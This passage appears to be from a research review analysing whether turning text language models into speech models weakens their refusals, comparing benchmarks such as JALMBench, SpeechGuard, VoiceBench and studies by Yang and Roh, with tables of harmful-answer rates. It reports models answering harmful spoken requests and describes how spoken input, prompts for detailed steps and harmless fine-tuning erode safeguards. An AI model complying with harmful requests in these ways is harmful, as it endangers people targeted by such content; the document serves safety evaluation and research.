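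The description of Vicuna is accurate about its training but overstates how unsafe its behavior is. On plain text, Vicuna 13B gave harmful answers in only 21.26 percent of attempts. Adding the request for detailed steps raised this to 61.77 percent. The same request raised Qwen-7B-Chat's rate only from 2.17 to 7.09 percent. This fits the earlier evidence from jailbreak templates that changes in wording easily weaken the refusals Vicuna learned second-hand.

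Counting per attempt makes SALMONN-13B look less safe than its backbone instead of safer. It gave harmful answers in 68.76 percent of its spoken attempts, 7 points more than Vicuna 13B's 61.77 percent on prompted text. The smaller SALMONN still looks 9.6 points safer than Vicuna 7B.

The reversal happens because SALMONN is more consistent from one attempt to the next. Among plain-text questions that got at least one harmful answer, SALMONN-13B averaged about 4.3 harmful answers in five attempts, and Vicuna 13B about 2.2. These averages are the per-attempt rate divided by the per-question rate, multiplied by five.

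On plain typed questions, the harmful-answer rate per attempt is 38.86 percent for SALMONN-13B and 21.26 percent for Vicuna 13B, which is probably its true backbone. Yang and colleagues do not discuss this 17.6-point rise. It is better evidence of adaptation loss than the Qwen comparison, even though Vicuna supposedly had no alignment to lose, but it is still not strong evidence. On prompted text the rise is only 0.8 points, perhaps because the prompts had already removed most of Vicuna's refusals, and on plain text SALMONN-7B's rate was 16 points lower than Vicuna 7B's.

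#### What the harmless answers looked like

Yang and colleagues attribute SALMONN's lower harmful-answer rates to its many irrelevant answers, which the judge counts as safe. The apparent safety gains therefore do not mean that SALMONN refuses more than Vicuna. Yang and colleagues also say the 13-billion-parameter version is more capable and gives fewer irrelevant answers, which would explain its higher harmful-answer rate.

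The evidence is a count of the opening words in each model's answers to spoken questions. Many of Qwen2-Audio's harmful answers began with numbered steps, while most of its safe answers were explicit refusals, such as "I'm sorry". SALMONN-7B began more than half of both its harmful and its safe answers with "To", as in "To create". Its safe answers were mostly failed attempts to help.

SALMONN-13B's safe answers also lacked the usual signs of refusal. About 28 percent began with "Yes", 27 percent with "To" and 16 percent with "The".

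An independent test supports this account of the smaller model. In *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, 82.69 percent of SALMONN-7B's replies to harmful requests in a neutral voice contained no standard refusal phrase, but GPT-4o judged only 34.23 percent to be unsafe. At least 48 percent of the replies were therefore neither refusals nor harmful. For SALMONN-13B, the rates were 79.62 and 72.88 percent, which means far fewer of its replies failed to address the request.

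The same test is some evidence against the claim that these models have no alignment. When the requests were typed, about 80 percent of SALMONN-7B's replies and 70 percent of SALMONN-13B's contained a refusal phrase, although at least 18 percent of SALMONN-13B's typed replies contained such a phrase and were still judged unsafe. It seems that much of Vicuna's tendency to refuse survived speech adaptation for typed requests like those in AdvBench, but mostly did not carry over to spoken ones. This is hard to see from SALMONN-7B's unsafe rate alone, which rose by 11 points with speech, while the share of replies without a refusal phrase rose by 63 points.

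Qwen-Audio follows SALMONN's pattern, not Qwen2-Audio's. About three quarters of both its harmful and its safe answers to spoken questions began with "The", often as part of "The question" or "The audio". Only 3.21 percent of the safe ones began with "I'm", which is about 1.4 percent of all its attempts. Openings are an imperfect test, because an answer that starts with "The question" could go on to decline the question as unethical. But if most of Qwen-Audio's safe answers were also failed attempts to help, it refused even less often than its rate of 77.24 percent suggests. The researchers discount SALMONN's low rates for this reason but don't make the same correction for Qwen-Audio.

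The t-SNE maps are weaker evidence about the Vicuna pair. Harmful and harmless questions overlapped for both SALMONN models and their backbones, which Yang and colleagues take to mean that none of these models is safety-aligned. But the maps for the text models used the prompted questions, and Vicuna lost most of its refusals in that setting, so a map of the plain questions might have looked different.

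### An average over two kinds of backbone

The study's other main finding is that open speech models answered 69.14 percent of the spoken harmful questions. This figure is the mean of four models' per-question rates. The researchers compare two of the models, the Qwen pair, with a safety-trained chat model, and the other two, the SALMONN pair, with Vicuna. The pairs look similar per question, averaging 66.96 percent for Qwen and 71.33 percent for SALMONN, but they differ more per attempt, at 42.4 and 60.4 percent. The per-attempt mean for all four models is 51.4 percent.

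The 69.14 percent figure shows that people could get harmful answers from all four models by speaking to them. It does not measure how much safety any of them lost, because it has no baseline for comparison. Applying the Qwen subtraction to all four models would give an average drop of 18.9 points instead of 45.15. The difference shows how much the choice of models matters, but 18.9 would be no better as a measure of adaptation loss, because it uses a wrong baseline for Qwen-Audio and includes SALMONN's irrelevant answers.

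Yang and colleagues' results for SALMONN-13B are also slightly inconsistent. For the other three models, the rates for the seven categories average to the overall rate, but for SALMONN-13B they average to 69.5 percent, not the reported 75.33. The higher number is more plausible, because 68.76 percent of the model's attempts were harmful. If the per-question rate were 69.5 percent, then for nearly every question that got a harmful answer, all five answers would have to be harmful. If the lower number were correct, the four-model average would be 67.7 percent, and SALMONN-13B would have no speech-input gap on the per-question measure.

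The rate of harmful answers also varies more between categories than between models. Qwen-Audio gave harmful answers to 98 percent of the spoken questions about malware and 34.67 percent of those about pornography. A different mix of topics could easily change the headline figure by ten points or more.

### How later papers cite the study

*Towards Holistic Evaluation of Large Audio-Language Models* (2025), a survey of evaluation methods, is the clearest case of a later paper treating the result as proof that safety is lost in speech training. It cites the study for "considerable safety degradation compared to their LLM backbones" in speech models generally, although the result comes from two Qwen models. It doesn't mention that the backbones of those two models are uncertain, or that the SALMONN comparison gives the opposite result when measured per question.

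*Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* uses the study more carefully, citing it for the finding that speech models are more vulnerable to spoken requests than to typed ones. Yang and colleagues' data support that finding for the prompts they used. But the paper also concludes that developers should preserve the text model's safety alignment during speech adaptation. That advice helps only if the text model had such alignment, and two of the less safe models in the paper's own results are SpeechGPT, which started from a base model, and SALMONN.

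Roh and colleagues cite the study to support the claim that safety alignment learned mostly from text "does not fully transfer" to audio. That claim is about a speech-input gap, and it can be true even if no refusals were lost. Elsewhere in their paper, they repeat the 69 percent average without breaking it down by backbone.

Yang and colleagues, who ran the original study, give both explanations in their follow-up paper. They summarise their earlier work as showing that speech models are more vulnerable than their backbones after being adapted to sound, but they also write that Qwen-Audio "lacks fundamental safety-alignment" and cannot refuse any harmful questions. To work out how to change the model's internal states, they needed examples of its refusals, which they could get only by adding a note to the prompt saying that the question broke safety policy and asking for a refusal. Their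 new training method then cut the model's harmful-answer rate per attempt from 56.65 to 7.54 percent on spoken questions and from 19.49 to 0.46 percent on typed ones, while needless refusals rose only from 1.14 to 2.51 percent. Success with later safety training like this does not show whether the model could refuse harmful questions before its speech training.

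## Comparing speech models whose backbones differ in safety training

If weak refusals mostly come from the backbone, speech models built on base models should give more harmful answers than those built on safety-trained ones. The study with the 45-point figure tested too few backbones to check this. Peng and colleagues' benchmark, JALMBench, covers ten open speech models with very different backbones and two commercial ones.

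### Ten open models and the same 50 requests

JALMBench mostly covers jailbreaks, but Peng and colleagues also gave every model 50 harmful requests from AdvBench with no attack added. They made the spoken versions with Google's text-to-speech system, using a neutral voice with an American accent. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 (safest) to 5, and the researchers counted a 4 or 5 as harmful. The table gives the percentage of answers counted as harmful, so one request changes the figure by two percentage points.

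| Speech model | Parent's safety training | Written | Spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spirit LM | None; base model | 68 | 30 |
| SALMONN 13B | Second-hand refusals | 38 | 32 |
| SpeechGPT | None; base model | 24 | 6 |
| VITA-1.0 | Undocumented | 12 | 42 |
| GLM-4-Voice | None described; base model | 10 | 12 |
| Freeze-Omni | Instruction-tuned | 6 | 0 |
| DiVA | Instruction-tuned, probably | 4 | 4 |
| VITA-1.5 | Unclear | 4 | 0 |
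| LLaMA-Omni | Instruction-tuned | 2 | 66 |
| Qwen2-Audio | None documented, if the parent was pretrained Qwen-7B | 0 | 4 |

With only 50 requests, these rates are rough. For a rate $p$ measured on $n$ requests, the usual 95 percent margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which comes to 13 points either way for a rate of 30 percent. The formula breaks down at zero, but a model that answers 5.8 percent of such requests would still score zero on 50 of them one time in twenty. The order of the safest models in the table therefore means very little.

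Comparisons between one model's written and spoken rates are more precise, because the requests are the same. LLaMA-Omni gave harmful answers to 1 written request and 33 spoken ones, so at least 32 requests went from a safe answer to a harmful one. Chance is also unlikely to explain the gaps in VITA-1.0, Spirit LM and SpeechGPT. The evidence is weakest for SpeechGPT, which gave harmful answers to 12 written requests and 3 spoken ones. Even in the least convincing case, where no request got a harmful answer both times, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only 3.5 percent of the time. In the other six models, the two rates differ by at most three requests, which could easily be due to chance.

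Peng and colleagues enlarged the plain set to 246 requests for the version they presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. LLaMA-Omni gave harmful answers to 9.6 percent of the written requests and 58.9 percent of the spoken ones, and Qwen2-Audio to 6.9 and 7.3 percent, so neither model's pattern changed. SpeechGPT's rates were 29.8 and 20.7 percent, which halves its gap. (GLM-4-Voice's spoken rate is uncertain in that version: one table gives 19.5 percent and two others give 26.4.)

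Five of the ten models had backbones with no known safety training, if Qwen2-Audio started from the pretrained Qwen-7B. On the original 50 requests, those five averaged 28 percent harmful answers in writing and 16.8 percent in speech. The three with instruction-tuned backbones averaged 4 percent in writing and 23.3 percent in speech. LLaMA-Omni alone raised their speech average above that of the first five; the other two averaged 2 percent. Backbones without known safety training therefore predict more harmful answers in writing, and in speech too if LLaMA-Omni is excluded.

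### Models that are already weak in writing

Spirit LM, SALMONN and SpeechGPT gave many harmful answers to typed requests, so difficulty with sound can't explain those answers. None of their backbones had safety training of its own, so these results are what we would expect if the models inherited the weakness.

It is not proof, because the typed score of a finished speech model combines what the parent already did with whatever adaptation changed.

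Spirit LM's backbone, the base version of Llama 2 7B, gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of 330 instructions in an earlier test. Spirit LM's rate on written requests is 68 percent. The two tests used different requests, prompts and judges, so the comparison is rough and the close match is partly luck. Still, a backbone with a rate anywhere near that had few refusals for speech training to remove.

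SALMONN's 38 percent on written questions is close to the 38.86 percent per attempt that Yang and colleagues measured for the 13-billion-parameter version on plain typed questions in the original study. They measured 21.26 percent for its backbone, Vicuna 13B. If that difference holds up, SALMONN inherited about half of its weakness on written questions and acquired the rest during adaptation.

Spirit LM and SpeechGPT both gave far fewer harmful answers to spoken requests than to written ones. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the models' poor performance on audio, and in the 2026 version both models, along with SALMONN, scored very low on ordinary spoken questions. If only comprehension changed, Spirit LM would have understood 44 percent as many requests in speech as in writing (30/68), and SpeechGPT 25 percent as many.

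A separate test of SpeechGPT supports this explanation. In *SpeechGuard*, Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024) had 15 people read 180 harmful questions aloud, then used Claude 2.1 to judge separately whether each answer was safe and whether it was relevant to the question. The table gives percentages of SpeechGPT's answers. The last two rows are calculated from the others by subtraction and division.

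| SpeechGPT's answers | Written | Spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 53.3 | 61.3 |
| Relevant | 97.8 | 73.9 |
| Safe and relevant | 53.3 | 43.9 |
| Relevant but unsafe | 44.5 | 30.0 |
| Unsafe, as a share of relevant answers | 45.5 | 40.6 |

When SpeechGPT addressed the question, it was unsafe nearly as often in speech as in writing. The first row shows it as 8 points safer in speech, but a quarter of its spoken answers had nothing to do with the question. This loss of relevance accounts for about three quarters of the 14.5-point drop in answers that were both relevant and unsafe.

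The model also gives harmful answers much more often in Peri and colleagues' test than in JALMBench. Its rates are 46.7 percent for written questions and 38.7 percent for spoken ones, compared with 24 and 6 percent in JALMBench. Peri and colleagues used a different judge and kept only questions that two leading text models had declined. A model's rate on one test is therefore not a reliable guide to its rate on another.

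### Models that are weak only in speech

LLaMA-Omni is the clearest case of weak refusals that inheritance can't explain. It was built on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1, and after speech training it still gave only one harmful answer to the 50 typed requests. Its speech-input gap was 64 points, so the weakness is in how it handles speech. Wang and colleagues found much the same split between typed and spoken input with other requests.

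Peng and colleagues attribute the high rates of LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0 on spoken requests to insufficient safety alignment for audio. This is probably right, but it mostly restates the result and doesn't explain why refusals that worked on typed requests failed on spoken ones.

VITA-1.0's rate rises from 12 percent for written input to 42 percent for spoken input, but this is harder to interpret because nobody has published a rate for its backbone, the developers' own tuned version of Mixtral. The backbone may have refused reliably, or it may have had only second-hand refusals, which can be as fragile as Vicuna's. In the second case, the weak backbone could contribute to the gap between speech and writing, even though the finished model looks fairly safe in writing.

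Adding speech to an instruction-tuned model does not normally produce a large gap between written and spoken scores. DiVA scored 4 percent both ways, and Freeze-Omni scored 6 percent in writing and 0 in speech. Both have frozen backbones, so their written rates should match those of the text models they were built on. This is true of no other model in the table whose training is known. Even for these two, the inference needs some caution, because in the 2026 version Peng and colleagues attached one second of silent audio to the written requests for several models. In the original study by Yang and colleagues, silence alone changed Qwen-Audio's answers considerably.

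Peng and colleagues suggest dividing the models differently, by how they take in sound. SpeechGPT, Spirit LM and GLM-4-Voice convert speech into discrete tokens. Peng and colleagues propose that such models may better inherit the backbone's text safety because their audio tokens lie closer to text tokens inside the model. These three models are not much less safe in speech than in text, but LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0, which use continuous vectors, are much less safe in speech.

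But all three token-based models started from base models, so they had little safety training to inherit, and two of the three understand speech poorly. DiVA, Freeze-Omni and VITA-1.5 also use continuous vectors and have no visible gap. Testing the idea would require building a token-based model and a continuous one on the same safety-trained backbone.

### Cautious models with weak parents

Qwen2-Audio doesn't fit the idea that speech models inherit weak refusals from their backbones. It gave no harmful answers in writing and two in speech, although its backbone was probably the pretrained Qwen-7B. Its later instruction tuning or preference training most likely taught it to refuse. If its backbone was instead Qwen-7B-Chat, it could have inherited its refusals.

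GLM-4-Voice is a weaker counterexample. It also started from a base model, but it gave harmful answers to only 10 percent of written requests and 12 percent of spoken ones. The source text for its spoken dialogues may have included refusals, or the base model may already have refused many requests.

Peri and colleagues show that speech training can add refusals that the backbone lacks. They built speech models on Flan-T5-XL and Mistral 7B Instruct, neither of which had explicit safety training. Their 160,000 spoken training examples combined general instructions from Alpaca with safety examples from MOSS, the chatbot project that also supplied SpeechGPT's conversations. They also fine-tuned the text models on written versions of the examples to produce text-only counterparts. The table gives the percentage of safe answers to the harmful questions for speech models that were first trained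 to transcribe.

| Backbone | Text model before training | Text-only twin | Speech model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL | 2.2 | 97.8 | 97.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 3.9 | 63.9 | 81.4 |
| Mistral 7B, safety-tuned in text first | 63.9 | – | 84.2 |

The speech models on the first two backbones gave safe answers far more often than their parent models, and more often than Llama 2 13B, which scored 75.0 percent in text. They also gave relevant answers to about 99 percent of the questions, so their safety did not come merely from misunderstanding them. Mistral's result depended on the transcription stage. Without it, the speech model's answers were safe 63.1 percent of the time and relevant 88.9 percent of the time.

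The two Mistral rows come close to testing one speech recipe on two backbones. One backbone started 60 points safer than the other, but the finished speech models differ by only 2.8 points, which is within the margin of error for 360 recordings. Because the recipe included safety examples, the comparison can't show how many refusals ordinary speech training would have removed. It shows that the backbone's safety may hardly matter once the training data includes enough refusals, so SpeechGPT's refusals aren't evidence that LLaMA refused.

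#### Why Qwen2-Audio looks so different in another test

Qwen2-Audio's 4 percent in JALMBench can be reconciled with the 56.67 percent in the original study by Yang and colleagues because the two tested the model differently. The original study used other questions and another judge, counted a question toward its figure if any of five answers was harmful, and sent a written request for detailed steps with each recording.

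Counted per attempt, the 56.67 percent becomes 28.11. Without the written request for detailed steps it falls again, to 6.17 percent by the figure in Yang and colleagues' follow-up or 10.06 by the one in the original. Only 2 to 6 points are then left for the different requests, judges and sampling settings to explain, and on 50 requests even 6 points is just three answers. (The split between counting and prompting depends on which is changed first, but together they account for nearly all of the difference.)

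The speaker-emotion study and the evaluation by Aloufi and colleagues also tested plain spoken requests, and their results agree with the lower figures. The model is generally cautious but weak when a written instruction comes with the recording, so a single rate can't describe both behaviors.

#### Three generations of Qwen

Yang and colleagues compared Qwen-Audio, Qwen2-Audio and the newer Qwen2.5-Omni on the FigStep questions before trying to make the models safer. The rates are percentages of attempts.

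| Model | Typed, with request for steps | Spoken, with request for steps | Recording alone | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 19.49 | 56.65 | not possible | 1.14 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 10.93 | 28.11 | 6.17 | 1.31 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 13.09 | 10.0 | 8.63 | 1.66 |

The harmful-answer rate for spoken questions fell by half between the first two generations. If both models started from pretrained Qwen-7B, as seems likely, the backbone can't explain the drop. Better speech comprehension can't explain it either, since a model that understands more harmful questions has more chances to answer them. The remaining explanation is the rest of the training, including the preference stage that only Qwen2-Audio is known to have gone through. The low rates in the last column also rule out a model that declines everything.

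The comparison with Qwen2.5-Omni is less informative, because Alibaba changed the backbone and the speech training together. Its only clear improvement over Qwen2-Audio was on recordings that came with a written instruction, where it did much better. It did slightly worse on typed questions, and on recordings alone it did worse or better depending on which of the two figures for Qwen2-Audio is right. The results for the three models therefore show that Alibaba largely closed the speech-input gap on this test, but not that a safer backbone was the reason.

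### Counting refusals and harmful answers separately

*Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* tested eight open models and two of Google's on all 520 AdvBench requests. The sample is ten times the size of JALMBench's original sample, so small differences are less likely to be due to chance. The researchers synthesised the requests in one speaker's voice with six emotions. At least three people checked each recording, and the team remade it if they disagreed about the emotion or its strength.

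For the open models, the table gives the percentage of replies without a stock refusal phrase (non-refusal) and the percentage that GPT-4o judged harmful (unsafe). The spoken requests were in a neutral voice.

| Model | Non-refusal, written | Non-refusal, spoken | Unsafe, written | Unsafe, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN 13B | 30.38 | 79.62 | 48.46 | 72.88 |
| Typhoon-audio | 56.35 | 84.23 | 45.19 | 64.04 |
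| SALMONN 7B | 19.81 | 82.69 | 23.65 | 34.23 |
| SpeechGPT | 8.85 | 34.62 | 19.04 | 17.50 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 1.15 | 5.19 | 1.15 | 3.27 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.96 | 6.92 | 2.31 | 1.54 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 2.69 | 2.88 | 2.88 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.92 | 0.38 | 0.96 | 0.19 |

The models fall into two widely separated groups, one with weak safety and one with strong, and each model is in the same group for written and spoken prompts. The groups mostly match the safety of the models' backbones. SALMONN and SpeechGPT are in the weak group, and DeSTA2.5-Audio, which has a frozen Llama 3.1 backbone, is in the strong one. Qwen2-Audio is again the exception. On this evidence alone, inherited weakness would seem to explain nearly all the results, but the researchers did not test LLaMA-Omni or VITA-1.0.

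The result also depends on whether one measures refusals or unsafe answers. Of the ten models, counting the two from Google, nine refused less often when the neutral voice replaced text, but only five gave more unsafe answers. SpeechGPT's non-refusal rate nearly quadrupled while its unsafe rate fell slightly, so at least 17 percent of its replies to spoken prompts were neither refusals nor harmful. With text prompts, its unsafe rate was 10 points higher than its non-refusal rate, so at least one reply in ten contained a refusal phrase but was still harmful.

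The speaker's emotion mattered much less than the choice of model. SALMONN 7B's unsafe rate varied by 12.5 points across emotions and was highest for the neutral voice. Emotion never moved a model from one group to the other. MiniCPM-o came closest, with an unsafe rate of 3.27 percent for a neutral voice and 16.92 percent for a very angry one. Testing only with a neutral voice may therefore understate the unsafe rate of some models that look safe.

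### How the choice of models shapes an average

With so few models and such different patterns, an average depends mostly on which models the researchers picked. These percentages are averages of the same JALMBench results on the original 50 requests.

| Models averaged | Written | Spoken | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten open models | 16.8 | 19.6 | +2.8 |
| With the two commercial models added | 14.2 | 16.3 | +2.2 |
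| Open models without LLaMA-Omni | 18.4 | 14.4 | −4.0 |
| Open models without Spirit LM, SALMONN and SpeechGPT | 5.4 | 18.3 | +12.9 |

Leaving out one model turns a small harm from speech into a small benefit. Leaving out the three models already weak on written requests makes the harm more than four times as large. The last selection is the most relevant to whether speech weakens existing refusals, because it keeps only models that refuse or otherwise safely answer at least 88 percent of written requests. The first selection is more relevant to how often someone who downloads an open speech model will get a harmful answer. Neither average measures adaptation loss, because the written results come from the finished speech models.

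A few models also drive the average in the speaker-emotion results. Across all ten models, the average unsafe rate rises from 14.7 percent for written prompts to 19.9 percent for prompts spoken in a neutral voice. The two SALMONN models and Typhoon-audio account for the entire rise, and the average for the other seven falls by 0.3 percentage points. These three models were already unsafe with written prompts, whereas the model whose safety dropped most with speech in JALMBench was almost perfectly safe with written ones.

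The 69 percent average in the original study by Yang and colleagues comes from an even narrower selection of models, one that includes no open model whose backbone is known to have had deliberate safety training.

By contrast, Peri and colleagues left two public speech models, LLaSM and Pengi, out of their benchmark because they found them "not sufficiently safety aligned". This was sensible because they wanted to test whether tiny changes to a recording could break a model's refusals, and a model that already answers harmful questions has no refusals to break. For the same reason, they attacked each model only on questions it had first answered safely. But a reader who treats the tested models as typical will overestimate how safe speech models were in 2024. Peri and colleagues did not publish scores for LLaSM or Pengi, so readers cannot add those models back into the average.

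## What speech training does to a model that already refuses

The best way to test whether speech training weakens refusals is to start with a model that already refuses most harmful requests. This can be a text model that developers then turn into a speech model, or a finished speech model that someone trains further. In both cases, researchers have measured drops in refusals that a weak backbone can't explain.

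### Harmful answers after training on harmless recordings

Roh and colleagues took three finished speech models, Moonshot AI's Kimi-Audio, Nvidia's Audio Flamingo 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni, and trained them further on harmless audio. Their main dataset has 6,083 spoken factual questions with short answers, such as "1955" for when the polio vaccine was developed. They froze the audio encoders and trained the backbones with LoRA. Before and after the training, they played each model the 520 AdvBench requests in a synthetic voice and used HarmBench's classifier to judge the answers.

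The table gives harmful-answer rates in percent before training and after training on random samples of a quarter, half and three quarters of the dataset.

| Model | Before | 25% of the data | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.62 | 5.38 | 2.88 | 32.69 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69 | 13.85 | 18.27 | 24.62 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19 | 5.19 | 12.31 | 10.96 |

Eight of the nine rates after training are higher than the model's starting rate. Qwen2.5-Omni went from 1 harmful answer to 64 after training on half of the data, and Audio Flamingo 3 went from 40 to 128 after training on three quarters. Kimi-Audio's first two changes, 4 more harmful answers and 9 fewer, could easily be chance, but at three quarters of the data it gave 170. Roh and colleagues give one result per sample size, so it is unclear whether Kimi-Audio has a tipping point or whether that sample or training run was unusually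 damaging. Some selections of harmless recordings raised the rate much more than a random sample did, and others lowered it.

The comparison avoids the baseline problem because it measures each model against itself before the training. A parent model that never refused can't account for a rise from 1 harmful answer to 64. The figures are less useful for ranking the three models, because Roh and colleagues trained them with different settings. They trained Kimi-Audio for five passes over its data at a learning rate of 0.0002, and Audio Flamingo 3 for three passes at 0.00002.

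All three models had low starting rates on AdvBench, but they were not safe in general. *VoiceAgentBench* (2025) tests voice assistants on tasks that require software tools. Kimi-Audio refused 51.78 percent of its harmful requests in English, Qwen2.5-Omni 19.72 percent and Audio Flamingo 3 7.45 percent. A model that did not refuse may not have done the harmful task either, since current speech models often fail at such tasks. Still, Roh and colleagues measured the loss of a model's ability to decline plain questions, which is the easiest kind of refusal.

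The training weakened the models' refusals far more than their reasoning. Roh and colleagues gave spoken reasoning questions to one heavily damaged version of each model, trained on selected rather than random recordings. Accuracy fell from 63.7 to 58.4 percent for Kimi-Audio and from 52.5 to 48.5 percent for Audio Flamingo 3, and rose slightly for Qwen2.5-Omni. The same versions gave harmful answers to 65.58, 24.42 and 30.09 percent of the AdvBench requests, respectively.

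It is less clear that sound was the cause. In the control with transcripts described earlier, two of the models had these harmful-answer rates after training on one selected quarter of the data.

| Model | Before | Trained on recordings | Trained on transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69 | 20.19 | 2.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19 | 9.42 | 16.35 |

Training on the recordings weakened Audio Flamingo 3's refusals, but training on the transcripts did not. Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals weakened more after training on the transcripts than on the recordings, so much of its loss may come from any further training on short factual answers. Roh and colleagues attribute the difference to the connectors. They argue that Audio Flamingo 3's connector compresses speech into vectors far from those of text, whereas Qwen2.5-Omni's audio vectors stay close to text, so both kinds of training affect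 the same refusals. Their explanation is plausible, but they fitted it to two models that also differ in their training data and learning rates.

### Do the models still recognise harm?

Roh and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models still detect harmful content but no longer refuse it. If that is right, the knowledge needed for a refusal is still in the model, and restoring refusals should be fairly easy.

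Their main evidence is a refusal direction. At each layer of the backbone, they recorded the original model's internal state $h_x$ at the last token of every AdvBench request $x$. They then split the requests into the set $R$ that the model refused and the set $C$ with which it complied, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x\in R}h_x-\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}h_x.$$

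They scaled $r$ to length one and measured how far each state extends along it. A high value means the state resembles those that preceded refusals. They kept the direction fixed and took the same measurement in the fine-tuned models.

In Audio Flamingo 3, the signal near the end of the backbone averaged about 186 before the training. It fell to about 34 in a version that answered 20.19 percent of the requests harmfully, and to about 8 in one that answered 32.12 percent harmfully. The version trained on transcripts, which refused more than the original, kept nearly all of the signal. For this model, the signal matches the behaviour well.

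The evidence from Qwen2.5-Omni is much weaker, because the original model complied with only one request. Its direction is the average of 519 states minus a single state, so it may reflect the topic or wording of that one request as much as refusal. To see how much this matters, suppose that states vary independently around their group's average with variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of the difference between the two averages is then

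$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{|R|}+\frac{1}{|C|}\right).$$

This is $0.027\sigma^2$ for Audio Flamingo 3, which gave 480 refusals and 40 compliant answers, and $1.002\sigma^2$ for Qwen2.5-Omni, 37 times as much. Qwen2.5-Omni's results also fit the account less well. Its value fell from about 310 to 37 after training on recordings but only to 42 after training on transcripts, although the transcripts led to more harmful answers. Roh and colleagues describe the drop after transcripts as the deeper one, but by these figures it is the smaller one.

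Even a perfect refusal direction would not show whether the models still recognise harm, because both groups of requests are harmful and the direction only separates refusing from complying. It also doesn't isolate refusals precisely. Only the 40 answers that the classifier marked as harmful count as compliant, so an irrelevant reply would count as a refusal. Roh and colleagues infer that recognition survived training because the encoders were frozen and process a recording the same way before and after. But their own map of the encoder's output shows harmful and harmless recordings heavily mixed together. If the backbone distinguishes them, freezing the encoder doesn't protect that ability.

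A safety instruction provides better evidence. When Roh and colleagues told the heavily damaged versions to refuse illegal, harmful or dangerous requests, the harmful-answer rates on AdvBench fell to 0 percent for Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 and 0.58 percent for Qwen2.5-Omni. A model that could no longer recognise harm could reach these rates only by refusing nearly everything. Giving the models harmless requests with the same instruction would show whether they do this. A more direct test would compute the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, as Foo and Lee did, and check whether it survives the fine-tuning.

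### Where the three models' refusals came from

Roh and colleagues assume that the models inherited their refusals from safety training in text and that nobody reinforced them with spoken safety examples. They use this assumption to explain why the refusals were so fragile, but it is doubtful for Kimi-Audio and unconfirmed for the other two models.

Moonshot AI started Kimi-Audio from the "pre-trained Qwen2.5 7B model", according to *Kimi-Audio Technical Report* (2025). That wording, the missing "Instruct" and the amount of later training (585 billion audio tokens and as many text tokens) suggest that this was the base model. The pretrained Qwen2.5 7B already refused about 35 percent of harmful requests in tests by Yu and colleagues, so Kimi-Audio may have inherited a tendency to refuse, but not one that came from safety training of Qwen2.5.

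Kimi-Audio probably learned most of its refusals later. For one part of its instruction tuning, the developers took ten public text datasets with about 12.7 million examples and converted the users' questions to speech. They removed material that is hard to say aloud, such as code and complex mathematics. The technical report doesn't state how many of the answers are refusals. If one in a thousand were, there would have been roughly 12,700 refusals before filtering, many of them in reply to spoken requests. That would be more than the few thousand safety demonstrations from which Llama 2 began to generalise. So speech training may have reinforced Kimi-Audio's refusals, but further training still removed many of them.

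Qwen2.5-Omni's language model started from "Qwen2.5", but *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) does not specify the version where it describes this step. Alibaba first trained with the language model frozen, then trained all the parameters on 1.2 trillion tokens of image, video and audio data, along with plain text. It then tuned the model on conversations, some of them spoken. Even if Qwen2.5-Omni started from a chat model, that much training could have worn away the refusals it inherited, and the later conversations could have taught it new ones.

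Audio Flamingo 3's backbone is the hardest to identify. *Audio Flamingo 3* (Goel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) names it only as Qwen-2.5-7B, which could mean the base or the instruction-tuned version. The paper also says the backbone has 36 layers, while Roh and colleagues counted 28, so the description may be wrong in other ways. If the backbone was the instruction-tuned version, the assumption about inheritance may well hold for this model.

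These doubts affect the explanation, not the measured rise in harmful answers. The larger limitation is that Roh and colleagues did not study the initial training that turns a text model into a speech model. They trained finished speech models on at most about 4,600 recordings, whereas the initial training can involve hundreds of billions of tokens. It may also include ordinary conversations in which an assistant sometimes declines, which a set of trivia questions lacks. The initial training could therefore do more damage than theirs, or less. The results apply most directly to someone who fine-tunes a downloaded speech model for a particular job.

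### One text model with two ways of hearing

*VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence about the first adaptation by comparing a speech model with the text model it came from. In one system, the speech recogniser Whisper transcribes the request and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers the transcript. The other system, LLaMA-Omni, starts from the same Llama model and uses an encoder from the same version of Whisper.

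Chen and colleagues gave both systems the 520 AdvBench requests as text and as synthetic speech, then counted the replies that contained a stock refusal phrase. They also tested other abilities, for example with four-option multiple-choice science questions. The table also includes DiVA, which has a frozen Llama 3 backbone. All figures are percentages.

| System | Refused, written | Refused, spoken | Science questions, written | Science questions, spoken |
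|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper and Llama 3.1 | 96.54 | 98.08 | 72.53 | 81.54 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 98.46 | 11.35 | 79.34 | 27.47 |
| DiVA | 99.23 | 98.27 | 76.70 | 25.49 |

The first two systems refused written requests almost equally often, but their refusal rates for spoken requests differ by 87 percentage points. The cause must lie in how LLaMA-Omni's developers turned the text model into a speech model. Both systems started with the same backbone, so its earlier safety training can't explain the difference. Poor recordings can't explain it either, since Whisper transcribed them well enough for Llama to refuse 510 of the 520 requests.

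(Wang and colleagues' safety scores for LLaMA-Omni and its parent match these figures to the first decimal place. The two papers should count as one measurement, not as independent confirmation.)

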